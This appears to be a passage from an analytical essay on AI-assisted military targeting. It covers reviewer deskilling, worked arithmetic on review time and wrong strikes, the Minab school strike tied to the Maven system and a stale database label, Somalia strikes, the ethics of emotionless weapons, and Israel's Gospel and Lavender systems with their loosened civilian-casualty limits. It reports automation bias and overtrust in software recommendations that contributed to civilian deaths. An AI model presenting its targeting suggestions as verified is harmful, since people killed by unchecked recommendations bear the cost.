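To catch a machine's errors, a reviewer needs some of the skill that the machine replaces. An analyst who has spent two years confirming the machine's yellow boxes may be slower to recognize a rocket truck that has no box around it.

Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed after inconsistent speed readings made the autopilot switch off and the crew stalled the plane. Automation had made flying much safer, but it had also reduced pilots' practice in difficult conditions, which may have left them less able to take over. It is hard to tell how much the lost practice mattered in this crash, because the flood of confusing alerts would have troubled a well-practised crew too.

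Ringquist and Thompson, two instructors at the US Army's staff school, think officers could lose moral skill in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), they follow Aristotle in holding that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases. A commander who habitually accepts the machine's answer may therefore lose the ability to notice what is morally important. They call this "moral deskilling" and think it could happen even if the AI makes decisions more accurate.

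Ringquist and Thompson offer an argument, not measurements, that officers lose skill at judgment when they rely on software. This is plausible for an officer who spends the day approving recommendations. It is less plausible for one whose software handles the routine cases and leaves her the hard ones, since she may get more practice at judgment than before. Ringquist and Thompson accept that refusing useful tools can also be imprudent. An armed force could find out which effect is stronger, the loss of skill or the added practice, by testing the same reviewers every six months on old cases with the software switched off. A falling score would be evidence of lost skill, at least for questions with a known answer. It would be much harder to measure whether officers had become worse at weighing civilian deaths.

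### A thousand targets in a day

Even a skilled and suspicious reviewer needs time. The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, roughly three times the campaign's daily average of 342 (calculated from Harper's figures).

The pace of strikes alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because targets struck in one day weren't necessarily all reviewed that day. Planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets long before the war and could have spent weeks on some of them. But a building can change use after an analyst has checked it, and a target that appears during the war can't have been prepared months in advance.

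Suppose 20 people, about as many as in the Army's Maven targeting cell, each worked a 12-hour shift and had to check 1,000 targets that day. Together they would have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target. That is far longer than the few seconds in the cadets' experiment, and longer than the much-disputed review times reported from Gaza. It is enough time to look at some images and read a summary, but not to learn who visits a warehouse on a particular day. The estimate also assumes that no one takes a break, attends a briefing or rechecks a colleague's target.

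Suppose 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong, or 20 a day, and reviewers accept 18 percent of those, roughly the civilians' rate in the aircraft experiment. Then 3.6 wrong strikes go ahead each day. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Case | Minutes per target | Wrong recommendations per day | Wrong strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14.4 | 20 | 3.6 |
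| Reviewers accept 8.3% of wrong recommendations | 14.4 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Reviewers accept 36% | 14.4 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 5% of recommendations are wrong | 14.4 | 50 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% are wrong | 14.4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 342 targets instead of 1,000 | 42.1 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 reviewers instead of 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 3.6 |

Halving the number of reviewers makes no difference in the last row because the calculation assumes that reviewers accept the same share of errors when they have half the time for each review. That share surely rises at some point, since nobody can check a building in two seconds, but none of these experiments measured how it changes between 14 minutes and seven. If halving the time doubled the share to 36 percent, the number of wrong strikes would also double.

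The 18 percent comes from an experiment with a very different task. Professionals with 14 minutes might do much better than young civilians with 10 seconds. But other differences could make them do worse. A rocket store is harder to recognize than a wing tip, and each reviewer in the starting case would see only one wrong recommendation among the day's 50, whereas about half the advice in the experiment was wrong.

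The table also shows that reviewers would have to become much more careless to cancel out the benefit of a more accurate machine. If the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, reviewers would have to accept 72 percent of the remaining errors, four times the original share, for as many wrong strikes to get through as before. In most cases the better machine is safer even with less careful reviewers. The gain disappears if the armed force uses the machine to strike more targets. At 4,000 targets a day, a 0.5 percent error rate again produces 20 wrong recommendations, and the same 20 reviewers have 3.6 minutes for each target.

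Cautious reviewers also reject some of the 980 correct recommendations. If they reject 5 percent of them, they block 49 sound strikes a day while stopping about 16 bad ones, so about three in four of their objections are mistaken. A commander under rocket fire who noticed this might tell them to object less, even though each of the 16 bad strikes could have hit a building full of people. The share of mistaken objections rises as the machine improves, because fewer of its recommendations are wrong.

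This kind of review only looks for errors, but Shereshevsky worries more about the strikes that properly pass it. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often left such targets alone, partly because they lacked the staff to find and process them all. In his example, a human process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. That speed would remove the limit that staff shortages had imposed without anyone having to choose it. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, and he leaves open whether armed forces in a bitter urban war would strike any less widely without the software.

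## The Minab school strike and the record on civilian harm

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military, and its building had once belonged to the base. The United States was using Maven to help select targets that day.

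Counts of the dead differ slightly. The conflict research group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded, and has identified 157 of the dead by name. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* lists them as 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. Amnesty International counts 156, as does Minab's prosecutor, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168. Airwars' figure is the easiest to check because the group publishes the names and ages.

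### What the United States has acknowledged

The American government has officially said very little. ProPublica reports that on March 7 President Trump told reporters the strike was "done by Iran", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said it was under investigation. Weapons experts identified American Tomahawk cruise missiles at the site, and Iran is not known to have any. On May 19 Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the school attack with American strikes. As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians there.

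The Pentagon had not published its inquiry or announced a release date by October 23, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) appeared. Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. Völkerrechtsblog notes that American officials have confirmed that AI helped analysts identify possible targets, but they were describing the whole campaign, not the school strike specifically. The public knows about the school's target record only from unnamed officials, satellite images and outside investigators.

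### The school in the targeting cycle

The base was a target that planners could prepare long in advance. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said it was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and Central Command maintained. The base was a lawful target, and the mistake concerned one building, the school. Amnesty found that guided weapons struck 12 other structures in the compound.

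Target development should have ruled out the school, and *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis published in March, places the likely failure at that stage. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target coding, still labelled the school as part of the base, although between 2013 and 2016 a fence had gone up between them, the watchtowers had come down and three public entrances had opened. The school's walls were blue and pink, and its online presence went back years. Officers at Central Command reportedly worked out the coordinates from the agency's data without checking it against current images.

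An analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The imagery's age may therefore explain less than it seems to, because a careful look would have revealed a school unless the military's image was much poorer than the commercial one.

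People should also trust an old label less than a recent one. Suppose 2 percent of military buildings become civilian each year. A label that was certainly right ten years ago then has an 82 percent chance of being right today. That is below the 90 percent threshold in the earlier example, so the label alone would no longer justify a strike, but someone who sees the label without its date can't know that.

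A Bloomberg investigation published in September cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, who described three failures: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' summary, the military's records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. The officials said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

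Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports from the same investigation that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it didn't. The headline names only AI as a cause, while Bloomberg's sources listed it alongside two others. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

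It is unclear which part of Maven produced the recommendation. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Software could have copied the site from an old list and ranked it without using a language model.

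The later checks seem to have relied on the same wrong label. A military lawyer who reviewed the target would have seen an IRGC building, and Orenstein argues that a legal review based on the old classification could not have exposed the error. Staff estimating collateral damage would also have expected few civilian deaths if they believed the target was an unoccupied military building. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

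Semafor's sources said that human reviewers would have rechecked the targets 24 to 48 hours beforehand. No public account names the officer who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. This was his own assessment, but it is probably right. If so, the strike had human involvement only in the weakest sense, and the person's approval did not protect the school.

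A Tomahawk has no crew who might see children in a yard and turn back. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. Orenstein writes that after the first impact the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile struck that room. If the missiles arrived close together under a plan fixed in advance, nobody had a chance to reconsider. The failure was worse if someone could see the result of the first strike before launching the next.

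The assessment after the attack initially moved faster than the public statements suggest. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. Commanders then held off for months on ordering the third stage, an intelligence review that would help explain what had gone wrong. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site. The United States hit some 12,000 more targets in the following five weeks, and another outdated label on the target list could have caused the same mistake again.

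### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings on September 17. It interviewed 73 people for a report that also covers the Iranian government's repression of its citizens, and examined satellite imagery, video and munitions evidence. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) says the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base.

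The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base or blast damage from a strike next door. It does not mean that anyone in the American chain of command knew the building was a school. The finding is compatible with the preliminary American assessment, which CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* describes as finding that US forces had probably hit the school by mistake, because officers could have aimed at the building while being wrong about what it was.

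The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding. The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and said that the United States had acted recklessly, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It noted that credible civil society groups thought the most likely explanation was failures in verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence. That explanation is consistent with what Bloomberg's sources said about the old intelligence. The mission's quoted findings concern what the attackers failed to verify and do not depend on whether software or a person failed.

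The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the statements quoted in the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, both criticized the Human Rights Council rather than any particular finding about the school. The report also covers a second strike, which killed 22 people in and around a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denied responsibility for that strike.

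### Whether the precautions were adequate

Under the law, commanders must make every feasible check, but they need not be right every time. What is feasible depends on the time, access and resources available, so an officer under fire may have to act on poor information. The United States also holds that an attack satisfies the duty of distinction if it was based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful.

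Orenstein thinks the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with even this flexible standard. The building could not move, American satellites could photograph it, and unclassified images showed its civilian use. The law also presumes that a school is civilian in cases of doubt. He treats the failure to check as a separate breach from striking a civilian building. Human Rights Watch similarly said the findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

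The best defense would be that staff had to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first day and could not check each one thoroughly. That defense would be strong for a unit responding to rockets already in the air, but it is much weaker here because the United States chose when to start the war and how many targets to strike that day. If a force could make any check infeasible by adding targets, the duty to take precautions would mean very little. A commander who lacks the staff to check 1,000 fixed sites can strike 600 of them and leave the rest for later.

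Another defense shifts some of the blame to Iran. The preface to Bill Boothby's legal analysis, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), raises the question of why the Iranians would put a school next to a military facility. The school's location would matter a great deal if the children had died in an explosion at the base, but the missiles hit the school itself. The building's history therefore explains how it was mislabeled without excusing the failure to check the label.

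Lawyers disagree more about whether the strike was a crime. Orenstein, writing before the Bloomberg and UN findings, argued that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. An error based on an old database entry would fall well short of that standard if nobody involved knew that the building was a school. The UN mission treated recklessness as enough. The difference matters because the organization had the correct information in the 2019 note, but there is no public evidence that the people who approved the strike had it. If investigators found that someone had warned them, even Orenstein's narrower standard might be met.

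He considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge for American service members. A prosecutor would have to show only that a particular person had a duty to keep the record current, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. If responsibility for the record was spread over several offices, there may be no such person, which would explain why the record went uncorrected and could also make the charge fail. Whether the strike violated the law of war was still under debate in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) published the first part of a new analysis of the question, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

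### Database failure or reliance on AI

Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. They point out that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was fixed and already known. In other early reports, Orenstein notes that officials thought an AI error unlikely, and a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

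The history of the building's record is the best evidence for this view. The label was wrong before Maven existed, and people reviewed the building repeatedly without correcting it, so a slower process might well have led to the same strike. An outdated map also led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, with no AI involved.

The case against the software is that its users stopped checking the intelligence themselves. If staff believed that Maven would flag bad intelligence, the lack of a warning would have reassured them, and they would have made an error of omission. Orenstein adds that software can make an old classification look like fresh analysis. An officer who sees a site on a ranked list may assume that it has just been reviewed, when the system has only copied the old entry.

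The two explanations are compatible, but evidence that the Pentagon probably holds could show how much each contributed.

| Evidence | Would point to the database | Would point to reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target lists from before Maven | The school was already on the list for an opening strike | The school was absent or low on the list, and Maven moved it up |
| Logs of what reviewers opened | They studied the imagery and missed the school | They approved the entry without opening the imagery |
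| What the screen showed | It displayed the age of the label | It hid the age or added a high score |
| That day's targets prepared without Maven | They had as many stale labels | They had fewer stale labels |

The last comparison would be the most informative because it would show whether Minab was typical of the process or an isolated failure. It could still be misleading, since staff may have kept the hardest targets for themselves.

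On the public evidence, the error probably began in the database, and the way the command used Maven probably removed a chance to catch it. That chance was small if staff used to spend the hours Maven saved retyping coordinates, but if they spent some of that time looking at pictures of the buildings, someone might have noticed a playground. Staff cuts were a third cause. The Pentagon's main center for preventing civilian casualties went from 40 employees to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), so fewer people had the job of asking who was in a building.

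### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

One disaster cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. The most direct attempt to find out is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars and The Intercept published together on November 18. It examines Somalia, where American special forces had carried out raids and drone strikes for over a decade. According to Katrina Manson's book on the project, Maven arrived at their base at Baledogle in December 2017. The study found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

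The American military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so researchers cannot compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not. They can only compare the periods before and after about December 2017, and anything else that changed around then could account for the result.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump approved a Pentagon request to treat parts of Somalia as an area of active hostilities. That allowed commanders to strike under looser rules than those of the Obama administration, which had required near certainty that no civilians would die. In terms of the earlier formula, the government had lowered the threshold before the software supplied any probabilities. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Somalia is therefore a good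 place to look for harm from careless use, but it is hard to isolate what the software contributed there.

The number of strikes also matters. Suppose a force carries out 20 strikes in a year and kills 10 civilians, then adopts AI and carries out 60 strikes that kill 18. Civilian deaths have risen by 80 percent, while deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The lower rate favors the software, but if the software made the 40 additional strikes possible, the 8 additional deaths are also part of its effect. Researchers need to state whether they are measuring the safety of each strike or the total effect of having the system, because one can improve while the other worsens.

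A stronger test would compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven came later. Parts of Yemen came under the looser rules in 2017 and might work for this comparison if Maven's arrival dates in the two countries differ enough. Researchers would also have to allow for better reporting, since more investigators on the ground can raise the recorded count of civilian deaths even when the actual number hasn't changed. Until someone does this, the Somali record is good evidence that Maven brought no obvious improvement but weak evidence that it made things worse.

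Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that his friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

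If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person then had to decide whether it was a threat. Without Maven, the three men would probably have driven on unnoticed. Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm if the ability to tell who has been detected doesn't also improve.

### How AI could reduce civilian harm

The best argument for AI support is that it can help with the kind of checking that failed at Minab. People are bad at rechecking thousands of old records because the work is dull and most of the records are fine. Software can compare every site on a list with a recent image and flag the ones that have changed.

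Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list have become civilian since anyone last checked. A program that flags 90 percent of the changed sites, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, would raise 67 alerts, 18 of them correct. The 20 reviewers from the earlier example could spend an hour on each alert and still have about 11 minutes for every other target. Eighteen of the changed sites would then get an hour's review, and the two that the program missed would get about 11 minutes. Without the program, every target would get 14 minutes, including all 20 changed sites.

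The rates in this example are invented, but the task is realistic. After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies people have missed. If the function works, the technology could have prevented the deaths at Minab, but nobody had used it for this kind of check. Advocates of AI can fairly say that critics should compare AI with the process that preceded it, which left a school labelled as a naval base for about a decade.

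The argument depends on software that is accurate in the field and reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. An experimental Air Force targeting system failed on both counts in 2021. It was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent, an Air Force general told Defense One in remarks that Military Times repeated. A commander who accepted targets rated at 90 percent confidence would expect 10 mistakes in a list of 100 and would get about 75. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the figure is weak evidence of current accuracy, but it shows why a force has to check a system's confidence against real outcomes before relying on it.

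The same figures are missing for the war with Iran. The White House said in April that every target struck in the first 38 days was legitimate, as the Arms Control Association reports, although news organizations had documented the destruction of civilian facilities. To learn whether Maven saved lives or led to more deaths, investigators would need a random sample of those targets, including ones journalists did not cover, and an honest finding about what each building was. They would also need the recommendations that reviewers rejected. Without those, a system that proposed many schools as targets would look as safe as one that proposed none, if reviewers caught every school.

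Even accurate alerts would help only if they reached someone with the time and authority to remove a target. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 correctly flagged it seven years before the strike, but in a tool that was not connected to the target list.

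## How emotion and politics shape the use of AI in war

Carl von Clausewitz thought three forces shape every war: passion, the hatred that drives people to fight; chance, everything they can't foresee; and policy, the political purpose behind the fighting. He compared a theory of war to an object hanging between three magnets, which swings unpredictably. AI mainly affects chance. Software that finds rocket trucks reduces how much a commander has to guess, but it doesn't change how angry the commander is or what the government wants, and both affect what the commander does about the trucks.

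Western scholars long treated passion as the opposite of reason. *An Object Suspended Between Three Magnets?* (Gardner, 2021) reviews newer research that finds the two hard to separate. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argues that people who can't feel emotion are poor judges of risk, because they can't attach good or bad feelings to the outcomes they imagine. In his example, a leader considering an air strike asks how it would feel to kill many civilians or to let some terrorists escape. Those feelings correspond roughly to C and B, the values that set the threshold for a strike.

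Emotion can also lead to bad decisions. Richard Ned Lebow argues that leaders whose standing has suffered feel anger or fear, and then play down the costs and risks of going to war. Stephen Peter Rosen thinks emotional memories help people act on confusing information, but can also make them decide before they have worked out the alternatives. *The Role of Emotions in Military Strategy* separates "integral" emotions, which concern the choice at hand, from "incidental" ones, which come from something else but can still affect it. An officer might approve a strike more readily, for example, because he attended a friend's funeral that morning.

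In experiments published in 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people rated risks as higher and avoided them, while angry people did the opposite. The experiments didn't involve military decisions, but the difference probably matters in a headquarters. A frightened officer may overestimate the chance that a building holds rockets, and may strike it if holding fire seems more dangerous. An angry officer may also strike, after underestimating the chance that it is the wrong building.

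Emotions such as anger spread through organizations. People can be furious about an attack on their group even if it harmed nobody they know. The political scientist Neta Crawford argues that group emotions shape how institutions gather intelligence, assess threats and write their standard procedures. Software can keep applying those procedures long after the people who wrote them have calmed down.

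### Machines without fear or revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, partly because they lack emotion. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It feels no anger or frustration, and programmers could make it less prone to scenario fulfillment, the distortion that Navy specialists suspected in the crew of the USS Vincennes. Arkin argues that robots would reduce civilian deaths if they did better than soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect.

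Much of his case concerns how badly soldiers behave. He cites the Army's 2006 mental health survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 percent admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information. According to Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?*, troops were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants if they had high rather than low levels of anger, had seen heavy combat, or had a mental health problem.

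The survey shows that the human standard is low, but it doesn't show that anger is the main reason. Suppose a third of the troops were very angry and mistreated people at twice the rate of the rest. If the overall rate was 10 percent, then 15 percent of the angry troops and 7.5 percent of the others mistreated people. Even if anger caused that whole difference, keeping everyone calm would have lowered the overall rate only to 7.5 percent. The survey also concerns troops who met civilians face to face. Staff who pick targets from a distance can do far more harm without meeting any civilians.

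Arkin's argument has become a standard objection to banning autonomous weapons. Article 36, a group that campaigns for such bans, responds in *War criminality* (2022) to opponents who say a ban would be morally counterproductive.

Other critics defend the emotions that Arkin would remove. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, concedes that emotion can lead to revenge killings and deliberate cruelty. But she argues that empathy and caution also restrain violence, and that killing should be difficult for the person who does it. A soldier who hesitates to shoot an enemy in the bath shows this kind of restraint. Wilson adds that AI is no more predictable than people, because its workings are so hard to inspect. An armed force could test this claim by giving people and software the same cases, though the results could differ between systems.

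Another reply starts from the fact that many of the worst crimes of the last century were orderly. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, begins with letters between the philosopher Günther Anders and Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt intense guilt over his minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that technology would let people take part in mass killing without knowing it, like screws in a machine. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage users to see the people they target as worth less, and that the users lose some of their own capacity for moral choice. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) extends this argument with the psychologist Herbert Kelman's ideas of dehumanization and routinization. In routinization, people repeat small steps so often that no step seems to be the moment to object.

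This history shows that killing can be inhumane even when nobody is angry. It is weaker evidence that an orderly system makes people cruel, because in cases such as the Nazi classification of people, officials built the system to carry out a policy that was already murderous. Hospitals also sort people by score, but to decide whom to save first, so what matters is who chose the categories and for what purpose.

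*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized human soldier.

### How anger reaches a machine that has none

Anger can affect what the machine does even if the machine feels none, because people choose its settings. Both sides of this debate concentrate instead on what the machine lacks. People decide how high a score makes someone a target, how many civilian deaths are acceptable, which people count as militants in the training data, and how long an analyst must spend on each case. They can change all of these the morning after a massacre, and the software will then apply the new settings to every case, just as it applied the old ones.

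A furious soldier can harm only the people within reach and may feel differently a week later. When anger shapes the limit on civilian deaths in an order, that limit applies across a whole territory until somebody changes it. But the order is easier to correct because it has a date and an author. A government can look up the limit and reverse it in an afternoon, which it can't do with the mood of a battalion.

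Using AI only to support human decisions, as Wilson proposes, therefore offers little protection against this problem. People still control the settings of a decision-support system, and if they are vengeful, it helps them take revenge in more places at once.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's campaign in Gaza provides the most detailed public evidence of how such settings change in wartime. On October 7, 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. In the bombing that followed, Israeli intelligence used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to help find buildings and other physical targets, and one called Lavender to help find people.

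The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say that the Gospel software combines data from separate databases and suggests objects that may have a military use, which an analyst then investigates. People choose the categories it works with. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), drawing on press reports, lists tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that Israel reportedly attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Making the software more accurate would not change whether such a category is lawful or wise.

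Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham how the software worked. Staff gave it data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics those members shared and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely each person matched them. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

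A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists characteristics that such a "target machine" might use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Bombing makes these signs much less useful, because people who flee their homes change addresses and lend each other phones.

Human Rights Watch believes that the software used positive-unlabeled learning, with training data made up of people the military had marked as members and a much larger group nobody had classified. The data had no confirmed civilians, so the results depended heavily on whom the military marked as members. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included civil defence workers, because staff had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If so, the software would have learned to identify rescue workers as likely members.

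About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but an officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed constantly with the threshold for marking someone. On a day without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

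That sentence undermines the 90 percent figure, which described Lavender at the threshold used during the check. Suppose that 20,000 people had scored above that threshold and 90 percent of them were members. Officers who were short of targets then lowered it and added 17,000 people, of whom 60 percent were members. The list would now have 37,000 names, about 8,800 of them wrong, and its accuracy would have fallen to 76 percent. All of these numbers except the total are invented, but lowering the threshold would reduce accuracy if the ratings were at all informative. The model itself would not have changed, and officers might still be citing the 90 percent figure.

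### The limits after October 7

Kingsley (2024) reported for the New York Times, in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, that besides the scores, the military also changed how many civilians an officer could put at risk. His team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and reviewed dozens of military records.

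| Date | What the orders allowed |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian deaths; sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| October 7, 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| October 8 | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| October 10 | No daily limit |
| November 5 | Special permission needed to endanger more than 10 when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
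| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes that deadly, except against the most senior Hamas commanders |

The military leadership issued the first of these wartime orders within hours of the attack. The army already had four risk levels, with limits of 0, 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths, and the order made the highest one standard. It also added the lowest-ranking fighters to the list of targets, and officers could now bomb them at home among their families. Strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians still needed approval from senior generals or sometimes politicians, who occasionally gave it when the target was a Hamas leader.

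Abraham's sources remember the figures a little differently. B. said the limit for a junior militant was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, then rose again. According to both investigations, the limit was far above Israel's earlier practice. It was also far above American practice in the war against Islamic State. A general who helped run that campaign said the limit for a low-level enemy commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission to endanger 15.

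The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, shows that Israel's rules had changed much more than its intelligence. When Israel struck his home in 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everybody escaped. The order of October 7 made such warnings optional, and three days later an Israeli jet bombed, without warning, a house he was visiting. His brother says the strike killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby. The Israelis had known who he was for years, and Kingsley doesn't say that software chose him.

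The limit also depended on an estimate of who was inside each building, and the military loosened its standards for making that estimate too. Instead of watching a building closely, officers often assumed that it had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they judged from phone use. In November 2023 Israel bombed a house in Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If 85 percent of the neighbourhood had left, the method would have predicted 2.4 people in the house, well within the limits then in force. But 52 people were sheltering there, and by the surviving brothers' count at least 42 of them died. American special operations officers warned that month that the method was dangerously inaccurate, as did Israeli air force analysts.

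A dozen officers told Kingsley's team that some of their colleagues had become less strict about procedure, and five senior officers used the same slang phrase, "harbu darbu", which means attacking without restraint. One of Abraham's sources, B., called the early atmosphere "painful and vindictive". Another, D., described "hysteria in the professional ranks" and thought the policy on killing senior commanders had "an element of revenge", though Abraham adds that nobody had told D. that revenge was the aim.

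B. also made Arkin's argument from experience. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there had lost people on October 7, he said, and "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But he also described superiors shouting for more targets, and said the threshold for selecting them dropped when there were too few. He may have been right that the software was steadier than a grieving soldier in judging who belonged to Hamas, but grief and pressure had already affected which people it could select and how many others could die with them.

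### What the Israeli military disputes

The IDF rejects most of this account. In its full reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said officers assess the expected civilian harm for each target individually. In a longer account of its own, last updated in October 2026, the IDF says an analyst must examine every suggestion independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also says neither tool can be the sole basis for choosing a target.

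The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by an officer of Unit 8200. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Human Rights Watch leaves open the possibility that he was describing a tool other than Lavender. He also stressed that people make the final decisions, which is the IDF's position.

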